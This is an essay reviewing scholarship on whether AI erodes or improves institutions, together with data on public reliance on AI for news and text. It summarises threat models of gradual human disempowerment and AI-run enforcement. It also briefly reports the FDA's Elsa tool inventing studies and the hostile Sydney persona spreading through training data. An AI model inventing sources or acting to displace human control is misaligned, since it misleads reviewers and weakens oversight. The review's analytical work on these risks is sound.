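### Institutions that no longer need people

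*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on dependence. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI plotting against them. This argument doesn't require AI to hold authority over anything, so the objections about office, enforcement and consent weaken it less. The paper suggests that office, enforcement and consent protected people partly because they required people to take part.

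Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why large institutions serve human interests as well as they do, even if imperfectly. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to run them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. A city has coffee shops, for example, because its residents earn money by being useful to someone and spend some of it on coffee.

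States need people even more obviously, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. To illustrate what happens when this need weakens, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Norway complicates their argument because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes wages and needs its people's work.

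The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. If AI can do those too, there may be no work left to move to. Firms that keep people closely involved in every decision would then lose business to firms that don't. Employers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and they pay no social security contributions on it. Expectations speed up the process, because students who think a profession is about to disappear won't train for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

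Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief going without human followers. The paper gives the example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes fell into in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring Sydney out in a model from a different company. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

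Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution can't be relied on to rescue a failing one, because harmful influence spreads between institutions just as well as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A rescue can also create a new problem. Suppose automation wipes out wages and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now rely on the state's goodwill, and the state has lost one of its main reasons to treat them well because it no longer needs their taxes.

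Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slaveholders, for example, needed slaves and treated them appallingly. Pensioners do fairly well in many democracies even though employers no longer need them, because they vote and other people care about them. Losing economic usefulness would therefore probably do the most damage where people's political rights were already weak. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those rights grew out of people's usefulness and may not outlast it. No modern state has yet tried to run without its citizens' labour, so the historical evidence can't settle this.

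### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be better off than ever while their share of influence shrinks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that people direct an entire economy worth 100 units. Later they direct 200 units, but the economy has grown to 10,000, and AI systems allocate the rest. People have twice as much as before but control only 2 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which are producing more elaborate art than before and sharing it more widely, while remaining marginal in the states around them. In politics, elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

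Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks rich. AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy while entertainment becomes almost free. If incomes doubled but land and energy prices tripled, a household could afford only two-thirds as much of either. Laws written for machines could become impossible to follow without a machine's help, and officials might come to treat human involvement as a source of error and delay. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

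Early prosperity could hide the danger. In a simplified model that the paper charts, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. A government watching wages would see them rise for most of that time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking other things, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated legislation has become. They say intervention is still possible, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

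### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the process would run so smoothly. He criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks that societies often correct problems through protest, strikes, regulation and revolt, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too hot, and that a scenario without these responses treats people as onlookers.

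His examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. He also points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He expects outcomes to differ around the world. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, so AI may spread through these societies at different speeds and with different effects.

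The complaint about feedback is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss voting, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and argue that each may weaken. But they say very little about who would fight whom, and Jedlička is right that this matters. People who had lost their jobs would have reason to attack AI companies, while people whose income depends on those companies would have reason to defend them, and which side wins could vary by country.

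Workers' resistance to new technology has had mixed results. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and mechanisation continued. The Swing rioters were more successful than their reputation suggests. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians on whom Jedlička relies for both movements, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' point that leverage comes from being needed.

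Timing therefore matters, because if wages rise before they collapse, most workers won't be angry until a strike can no longer hurt their employers. The screenwriters, however, struck early, over what they expected AI to do, and Jedlička's main idea is that expectations can change the outcome. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to escape human control could instead prevent the escape, by provoking a strong enough reaction. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI begins improving itself beyond human reach.

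The effect of uneven adoption is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues think that a country which holds AI back will lose power to countries that don't, so caution in Europe might only delay the same result there. This argument holds only if handing over control brings a very large advantage. If the advantage is modest, a cautious country could accept being somewhat poorer, as countries do now when they limit working hours. Neither paper estimates how large the advantage is.

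Conflict can also increase the use of AI instead of limiting it. A government facing riots has a new reason to buy AI surveillance, and one facing a hostile neighbour has a reason to automate its army. Jedlička accepts that the authorities may suppress a revolt and come out of it stronger. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging risks only by the societies that survived them. He allows that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before an uprising interrupts it, seemingly without warning.

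Kulveit and colleagues expect that a late uprising could not win over the police or the army, because both would be automated, and machines that obey their owners will not change sides. In Petrograd in February 1917, by contrast, soldiers ordered to fire on the crowds mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

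## Whether AI hollows out institutions or makes them work better

Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people, while Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is already weakening institutions that still depend on people. The two law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which they say include the rule of law, universities, the free press and democracy. Their argument covers language models and older software that makes predictions or decisions, such as facial recognition and automated content moderation.

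Other scholars expect AI to make institutions work better, and their arguments start from slow courts, overloaded officials and people who get no help. The two camps often describe the same change, such as software that carries out instructions exactly, but disagree about whether it is an improvement.

### What institutions need from people

Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the norms and values that circulate in a field such as medicine or education. Defined this way, an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it trust its purpose and competence. A newspaper that never prints corrections, for example, can lose that trust even if it keeps its offices and staff.

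Hartzog and Silbey also value an institution's ability to change without falling apart. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature births after the polio vaccine succeeded. Such a change requires people in the organisation to notice that its purpose is out of date and persuade one another to change it. Hartzog and Silbey think AI makes people less likely to do either.

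Their argument relies on an affordance, a property of an object that prompts people to use it in a certain way, as a mug prompts people to lift it. AI prompts people to hand over tasks, and the harm follows when they do, whatever anyone intended. One of their main examples fits this argument poorly. The Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump in 2025, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine databases that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy. But its leaders wanted to shrink those agencies anyway, so the episode is weak evidence of how AI affects an office whose managers want it to thrive.

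### Expertise, decisions and isolation

The damage to expertise begins when software seems good enough that managers feel budget pressure to replace people with it. Those who leave no longer train successors, and those who stay get less practice. The staff become less skilled and less valued when the AI is right, and someone still has to spend time fixing its errors. The US Food and Drug Administration gave parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which reportedly kept inventing studies. Reviewers can catch an invented study only by checking, and they will catch it faster if they still know the literature.

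Hartzog and Silbey count only the harms when they conclude that an institution loses whether AI is right or wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital would lose by hiring a brilliant specialist, because her colleagues would lose skills by deferring to her when she is right and have to fix her mistakes when she is wrong. This reasoning leaves out the patients she treats correctly. The comparison is imperfect, since a specialist can also explain what she is doing and train the next specialist. The argument depends heavily on whether AI can do the same for junior staff, and so far the evidence on lost skills consists largely of workers' reports about themselves.

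They also say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that claim out of date. A narrower version still holds, because AI cannot use the fact that a local factory closed last week unless somebody records it.

The second mechanism is that automating decisions can hide the rules behind them. Suppose an insurer uses software to choose which medical bills to pay. A patient whose bill is refused probably learns only that her costs have gone up. She can't see the rule behind the refusal, so she can't dispute it, and staff who might have noticed that the rule was unfair never see it applied. Somebody still made a moral choice about whom to cover, but that person may have been a programmer with no medical training.

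In one hypothetical case, the tax authority bills someone for $100,000 and cannot explain the figure, but assumes it is right because a machine has no human bias. A language model would change the complaint about missing explanations, because it can write a polite page of reasons for almost any result, while older scoring software gave a number. Those reasons may have had little to do with the result, but they at least give the taxpayer something to dispute on appeal.

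Hartzog and Silbey also value people who refuse to follow instructions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that software in his place would have had any reason to defy its instructions. But Petrov was working with a machine, so his example supports keeping someone who can overrule the machine, which is compatible with using it.

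Their third charge is that AI isolates people. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves. 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent thought them less trustworthy. The figures include no comparison with sloppy work done without AI, which would presumably also make people think less of the sender.

The more ambitious part of the argument that AI hollows out institutions draws on *Bowling Alone*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam. He argued that societies depend on a general expectation that people who do favours will eventually receive them, and that people learn this by dealing with one another. An AI agent that does someone's shopping removes some of those dealings, such as a chat with the pharmacist. But Putnam dated the American decline in community life to the 1960s, so it is hard to tell how much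 AI adds to it.

### Why they don't trust better governance

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed conditions under which a bureaucracy could use AI legitimately: identifiable people remain accountable, staff can verify that a system is working, and agencies keep AI out of any task where it would weaken their legitimacy. The conditions are meant to prevent what Schmitz and Bryson call ethics sinks, arrangements that leave nobody responsible.

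Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards rarely withstand deadlines and the pursuit of profit, because companies weaken them and tired employees take shortcuts. The paper also makes the much stronger claim that AI would substantially harm institutions even in its best possible use.

The difference between these claims matters for policy. If safeguards fail because of money and fatigue, a strict regulator could help, for example by requiring enough staff to review decisions properly, but no regulator could prevent a harm that comes with every use. Most of their evidence supports the claim about money and fatigue, and so do their remedies. These include bans on practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, but neither ban would affect a judge's drafting software or a student's chatbot.

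One of their footnotes suggests that institutions can resist. When companies such as Lexis offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they trained students to use them, universities responded by building free public collections of law, such as Cornell's Legal Information Institute. The schools kept using the technology but depended less on the companies selling it.

### Perlman's question

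Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to be, with open deliberation and a shared purpose. Real courts and universities often fall well short of that.

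The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's best example, in which someone with a legal problem who cannot afford a lawyer must choose between a flawed chatbot and no help. Horwitz also notes, with some amusement, that Perlman used Claude to draft most of the text from his own points.

Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case in which AI falsely accused some 30,000 parents of fraud. Software did help select families for investigation, but officials demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes, and the courts allowed this for years. A comparison with a well-run benefits office would attribute the whole disaster to the algorithm, even though much of the harshness came from the law and the people applying it.

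AI's effect on an institution can also be judged against where the institution was already heading. If public trust in universities fell by two points a year before chatbots and kept falling at that rate afterwards, anyone who simply compared trust before and after would wrongly blame AI for the decline. Horwitz thinks institutions began to erode long before chatbots. In 2020 reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the head of the opinion pages, a department separate from their own, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped respecting institutional roles. He suggests AI is accelerating a decline that was already under way.

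Perlman's comparison also has a weakness, because the lack of legal help is partly a political choice. If officials see poor tenants getting by with chatbots, they may feel less need to pay for lawyers. AI would then help each tenant more than no help at all, but it would also make her less likely to get a lawyer. Comparing institutions with an ideal at least takes into account that tenants lack lawyers.

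Horwitz describes the dispute as one between cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI gives the public benefits worth 10 units a year for ten years and has a probability p of destroying an institution worth 1,000 units. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours using AI if p is below 10 per cent, because the expected loss of 1,000p is then less than the total benefit of 100. Someone who thinks the loss would be irreversible might refuse even at 1 per cent. Hartzog and Silbey don't estimate p. Perlman thinks the future will probably unfold in ways nobody can yet imagine, which is a fair criticism of Hartzog and Silbey's confidence but also makes it difficult for him to weigh benefits and harms.

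### Officials without the usual limits

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes the most developed case for AI in government. It looks further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper begins with Simon's concept of bounded rationality.

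The sociologist Max Weber identified four pressures on bureaucracy: officials must do more things faster, stay impartial, act predictably and apply increasingly complicated law. AGI agents could work quickly and in parallel, keep personal feelings out of decisions, treat like cases alike and take the entire rulebook into account. Speed is the most believable of these benefits. Predictability is less certain because current models' answers vary so much.

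Like Hartzog and Silbey, they use the US tax authority as an example, but they describe a real case. The agency's software automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Rich people's returns are too complicated for the software. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of the automatic audits. A more capable system could overlook trivial discrepancies in the simple returns and work through the complicated ones.

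On this account, the existing automation is unfair partly because it isn't capable enough, which seriously challenges the view that more AI means more harm. Whether a more capable system would be fairer still depends on how the agency uses it. A system that can audit millionaires cheaply can also audit cleaners for even less, and cleaners are less likely to have accountants who can help them contest an audit.

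Bullock and colleagues also report a case in which better software was not enough. A tax department tested a model for detecting bogus firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms the model flagged did not exist. But the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up, so officials' limited attention was not the only obstacle.

Part of the case for AGI is true by definition. If AGI is at least as good as people at every decision, then letting it decide will improve decisions, or at least not make them worse. Farrell and Shalizi object in *AI as social technology* that officials must also bargain over conflicting aims, which raises the question of whether "good" has a settled meaning in such cases. Somebody also has to answer for the result, and Bullock and colleagues accept that nobody can punish an AI as they would a person. They also accept that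 one model used by many agencies could spread a harmful decision faster than local oversight could catch it.

### The price in liberty

"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" warns that AGI could threaten liberty by making the state either too strong or too weak. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush people and one too weak to protect them. AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side.

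Perfect enforcement is one way to leave the corridor. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police officers mostly ignore it, but software makes every rolling stop visible to regulators. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them strictly. Bullock and colleagues hope that automation will embarrass legislatures into fixing such laws, though a legislature could also keep them for the revenue from fines.

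A government that holds back from AI also faces risks. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that bad actors with AI could outmaneuver a government that adopts it too slowly, while hasty adoption could enable surveillance. For instance, a tax office that relies on human inspectors might face companies whose AI designs financial structures too complex for any inspector to follow. Hartzog and Silbey give little attention to the risks of holding back. Horwitz mentions a precedent from the newspaper industry, where typesetters went on strike against computers, failed to stop them and helped put four newspapers out of business.

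The deepest disagreement is about obedience. Bullock and colleagues say one possible benefit of AGI is that it would reliably pass on legislatures' wishes to agencies. Political scientists have long studied officials who delay, ignore or reinterpret their instructions, and have usually treated this as a problem. But these habits can also protect people, as when the soldiers in Petrograd disobeyed. Nobody would refuse a monstrous order in an agency that carried out every order exactly.

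Bullock and colleagues see this danger. They warn that AGI controlled by a few people would be incompatible with a free society, and they propose agencies that combine AI with human oversight. The dispute is then over whether such oversight would last. Hartzog and Silbey's point about budgets is most persuasive here, because a reviewer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 looks expensive whenever a finance minister needs to save money.

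### Ball's new institutions

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the think tank where Hammond works, expects AI to replace some institutions. In *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) agrees with Hartzog and Silbey that institutions consist of people and their habits, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks those habits rest on unspoken assumptions about what is easy or hard, so institutions have to change when technology changes what is easy.

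Ball's example is science. Researchers load samples one at a time into instruments built for individual users, then write up the results in individual papers. He compares this to baking a thousand cakes a day in a thousand home kitchens, when it would make more sense to build a factory with different equipment and jobs. In his factory for science, robots and AI agents would run millions of experiments in parallel and analyse them continuously, and human readers would be only an incidental audience. People would contribute the questions and goals.

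Ball expects existing institutions to reform in some places and new ones to outcompete them in others, "sometimes viciously". He worries most that people will fight change so hard that they preserve today's institutions unchanged.

The cake factory analogy doesn't explain how anyone would catch errors. Customers can taste a bad cake, but a scientific result may look fine and be wrong. A published paper gives other scientists a fixed claim to test, cite or retract, even if it is slow and frozen in time, as Ball complains. Computers can now check mathematical proofs, but nothing comparable exists for most of biology. An automated laboratory could make up for this by repeating every experiment ten times, which few human laboratories can afford. That would depend on whether its funders paid for repetition or only for new discoveries.

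Competition also threatens some institutions more than others. Factories beat home bakers by selling cheaper cakes, and a faster private laboratory might similarly draw money and talent away from universities. But a litigant who loses in a supreme court cannot take her case to a competing one. Ball's forecast is therefore more plausible for research or the press than for courts, where replacement would need a change in the law.

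### Current systems and later ones

Hartzog and Silbey write about AI as it is designed now. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who admires their paper, urged them in *How Generative AI is destroying society* to add "Generative" to its title, since the critique concerns current approaches and not every possible kind of AI. But the word would be an awkward fit, because their evidence also includes older predictive software.

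Better models would weaken some of their objections and strengthen others, including the worry about expertise. Elsa's successors may stop inventing studies, but as AI makes fewer mistakes, managers have less reason to train people who could spot the remaining ones.

Most of the benefits Bullock and colleagues describe would come from later systems. They report that a US government inventory begun in 2023 listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in federal agencies, mostly for sorting data and supporting decisions, and that none involved agents doing varied and complex work alone. Agents have since become far more capable, so part of the argument about AGI is closer to applying today, but this doesn't show that a tax department would act on what such an agent found.

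Hartzog and Silbey claim that even the best possible use of AI does serious damage to institutions. One well-documented exception would contradict this, such as a hospital that used AI heavily for ten years while its junior doctors became as skilled as those elsewhere and its staff kept challenging bad rules. It would not contradict the claim that most uses do serious damage. Perlman's case would be weaker if tenants who relied on chatbots lost their homes more often than similar tenants with no help.

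For Bullock and colleagues, it would be a bad sign if an agency got much better software but still audited mainly the poor, or if it quietly removed its human reviewers. Ball's forecast would look wrong if automated laboratories became common and universities absorbed them, or if the laboratories' results replicated less often than ordinary results.

Some results would support both views. Imagine an office that makes 1,000 decisions, gets 50 wrong, and corrects 20 of those on appeal, leaving 30 people with a wrong decision. After it adopts AI, it gets only 30 wrong, but errors are harder to challenge and it corrects just 6. Now 24 people are left with a wrong decision instead of 30, but anyone who receives one is half as likely to get it corrected. From its appeal figures, the office would see only that corrections had fallen from 20 to 6, which could mean better decisions or a worse appeals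 process. To find out which, it would have to ask independent reviewers to decide a random sample of its cases again.

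## How far societies already rely on AI for information

Both sides of the argument about institutions assume that people rely heavily on AI or soon will. Current reliance differs between transmitting, processing and storing information. Many people now receive information through AI, and AI is used to produce a growing share of published text, but official records are still kept almost entirely outside AI systems.

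### News, answers and advice

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveys the public about AI every year. For the 2026 survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine mostly rich countries in August and September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, 51 per cent of respondents had used generative AI in the past week, up from 34 per cent a year before, and daily use rose from 16 to 28 per cent.

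*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, in the same six countries, 38 per cent had used AI in the past week to get information, up from 11 per cent in 2024, and 20 per cent had asked it for advice. Only 9 per cent had used it for news, though that was three times the share in 2024.

A much larger survey, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, found almost the same figure for news. It covers almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, but only 1 per cent call them their main source. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*, from the British regulator Ofcom, reports a higher figure of 21 per cent of UK adults, but Ofcom asked about use in the past month, which includes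 people who tried it once.

In the United States the weekly figure is 12 per cent, which ECO reports is close to the online reach of CNN or the *New York Times*. The comparison slightly favours AI because it compares all chatbots combined with a single news organisation. It also doesn't account for how long people spend with each, or for the fact that chatbots' news usually relies on newsrooms' reporting.

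Many people also get AI answers without asking for them. Simon reports that 57 per cent of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. The Social Science Research Council reports 54 per cent for 2025 in a slightly different set of countries, so such exposure has grown far less than deliberate use.

Whether people saw an AI answer matters less than what they do next. AI assists people who use its summary to find a good source and then read that source, but those who stop at the summary have delegated the choice of what to read and believe. In the 2025 survey, only a third of people said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never did.

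People who get news from chatbots may check sources more often. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents, or nearly half of those users, said they always or often click through to the original story. The figure for search was 19 per cent of all respondents, but the two figures are not directly comparable because so few respondents used chatbots for news. The answers are self-reported, and respondents may overstate how carefully they check.

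People seem to be turning to AI more for convenience than out of trust. In the nine-country survey, 64 per cent gave speed and ease as a reason for using AI, while 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Still, about three-quarters of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers.

Generative AI users are more likely to say they use search engines and news sites less than to say they use them more. ECO reports a gap of 13 percentage points for search engines and 3 for news sites. These figures show the direction of change but not how many searches disappeared. They also don't show that AI has become infrastructure, since people could probably go back to the older sources easily for most factual questions.

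In a Gallup study of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries, 82 per cent had used AI to look something up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). These figures are medians across countries and count anyone who has ever done these things (Pplware, *Amigos reais ou virtuais*). Gallup drew random, nationally representative samples only in Kenya and South Africa, and elsewhere used online samples without random selection (Infobae, *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026).

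Regular use is much lower. Only 20 per cent of the young Americans in the study used AI daily, compared with 39 per cent of the young Brazilians. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, finds that 24 per cent of all US adults use chatbots daily. Teenagers and students are unlikely to use AI less than their parents do, so the gap between the two US figures probably comes from differences in sampling and wording, and all of these percentages are rough.

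Some of the advice people get from AI concerns matters they used to take to a professional or a priest. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 67 per cent of American users of AI companions in May 2026 had asked for health or lifestyle advice, 41 per cent had asked about money and 30 per cent about legal matters. Some had also used the AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs (26 per cent) or to think about how to vote (11 per cent). These percentages cover only companion users, who are presumably more willing than other people to confide in a machine, and they don't show whether the users went on to see a doctor or lawyer.

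### Text written with AI

Processing is harder to measure than transmission because outsiders usually see only the finished document, not how someone produced it. Researchers therefore run published text through detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of language models.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected about 186,500 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of them AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent mixed, or about 9 per cent in all. The rate was 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI.

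Detectors make two kinds of error, and a little algebra shows how they distort a count. Let p be the true share of AI text, s the proportion of AI text that the detector catches, and f the proportion of human text that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose that a detector catches 80 per cent of AI text, wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text, and flags 17.6 per cent of a collection. The true share of AI text is then 20 per cent. The raw count is too low here because the missed AI texts outnumber the wrongly flagged human texts.

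False alarms can explain very little of the newspaper result. An outside test put Pangram's false alarm rate at 0.08 per cent, which would mean that about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were flagged wrongly. Pangram's maker employs some of the researchers, so an independent check is useful. When the researchers ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles, its results matched Pangram's for 98.4 per cent of the articles Pangram had labelled human but only 78.4 per cent of those it had labelled AI. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6 per cent of it. The overall total is therefore fairly reliable, but the label on any single article is much less so.

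Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for both errors in a study of the whole web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Almost no page from before 2022 could contain AI text, so nearly every flag on those pages was a false alarm. They used these flags to estimate f, and texts of known origin to estimate s. They let both rates vary, for example with language, and estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Since the start of 2025 the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

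Most of the growth came from obscure sites. The researchers ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. The share of AI text was 27.5 per cent in the lowest tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and 11.6 per cent in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and the European Union. A page count gives the dog walker's page the same weight as an encyclopedia article that thousands of people read, so AI text could well make up less than 24 per cent of what people read on the web.

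Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI on about 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33 per cent for English-only pages a month later. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, and Pew used an open version of Pangram, one of the two detectors in the other study. Pew reported the share that the detector flagged, without correcting it. If correction alone explained the gap, the detector would have to miss roughly two-thirds of the AI text, which is a lot. The two teams may also have used different thresholds for counting a page as edited by AI. Until somebody reconciles the figures, the evidence supports only a rough range of between a tenth and a third of English pages.

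Pew Research Center's other headline figure, 35 per cent, applies to pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a date that software can read, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random sample.

AI-generated text has also spread in specialist publishing. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 11.2 per cent of open-access medical articles as containing such text as of March 2025. It had flagged between 0 and 2.2 per cent in the months before generative AI became popular, so most of the articles flagged later probably do contain AI-generated text. The detector flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. The other authors may have used one lightly, or the detector may have missed it.

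These counts don't distinguish between people who use AI to help with their work and people who hand the work over to it. A page can be flagged whether a reporter asked a chatbot to tidy her own paragraphs or an editor published a machine's article unread. The amount of AI text also doesn't measure how many decisions AI has made or how important they are, since a one-word refusal from a benefits office matters more to the applicant than a page of website copy.

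### Government, offices and software

American government websites contain relatively little AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 5.8 per cent of pages on .gov addresses, compared with 29.5 per cent on .com. This estimate covers what agencies publish, not their internal memos or case files. The US inventory lists more than 1,000 federal uses of AI but does not measure how much each is used. It counts a tool that two people tried and a system that sorts millions of forms as one use each.

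The nine-country survey measures office use only indirectly, through the 9 per cent of respondents who have a paid AI service through their work or school. This leaves out employees who use free or personal accounts, perhaps without telling anyone. AI agents, which could take over whole tasks, are still uncommon among the general public. Simon reports that 67 per cent had not used one in the past week and 14 per cent had used one for a real task.

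Programmers adopted AI earlier than most people. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all programmers, and the figure overstates actual use because it includes those who only planned to use the tools. AI-written software can carry out tasks as well as inform people. Once a programmer accepts the code, it can calculate tax bills or reject forms for years without further involvement of AI.

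### Where the records are

No state is known to keep the only authoritative copy of a law, title deed or birth record in a model's weights. If the drafting tool in the Los Angeles court were deleted, the judges would lose some time, but every statute and precedent it cites would still exist. Similarly, deleting a chatbot that answers questions about a land register or a tax code would leave the register or code intact.

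Some records need fixed wording and amendment procedures, which model weights lack. People still lead the archival work that Marchal and colleagues think AI agents could take over.

No registry protects informal know-how. A programmer who fixed an obscure fault ten years ago might have posted the solution on a public forum, where others could find it. If she fixes it with a chatbot today, the solution may exist only in her private conversation and her code.

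### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Grokipedia

The first good evidence of this shift came from Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was not much help. This controls for any decline that all the sites shared. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to the other sites.

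Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the lost quarter of posts included useful ones as well as repeated beginner questions.

Programmers asked roughly 108,000 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022 and 26,000 in December 2024, according to the site's public database. AI was not the only cause of this decline, since questions had peaked years before ChatGPT and many users complained of strict moderators. The counts don't show how many of the missing questions got a good answer elsewhere, but the site has no public copy of those questions and answers.

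Wikipedia has lost far less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views over the preceding months were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. It made this comparison after improving its bot detection, because some bots had been passing as people. The foundation attributed the fall partly to search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text.

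Page views understate how much people depend on Wikipedia, because someone who reads an AI answer drawn from an article doesn't count as a visitor. A drop in visits also doesn't necessarily mean a drop in edits, since most readers never edit. But the Wikimedia Foundation worries that the site could lose editors and donors over time, because both start out as readers, and people who never see the site are unlikely to become either.

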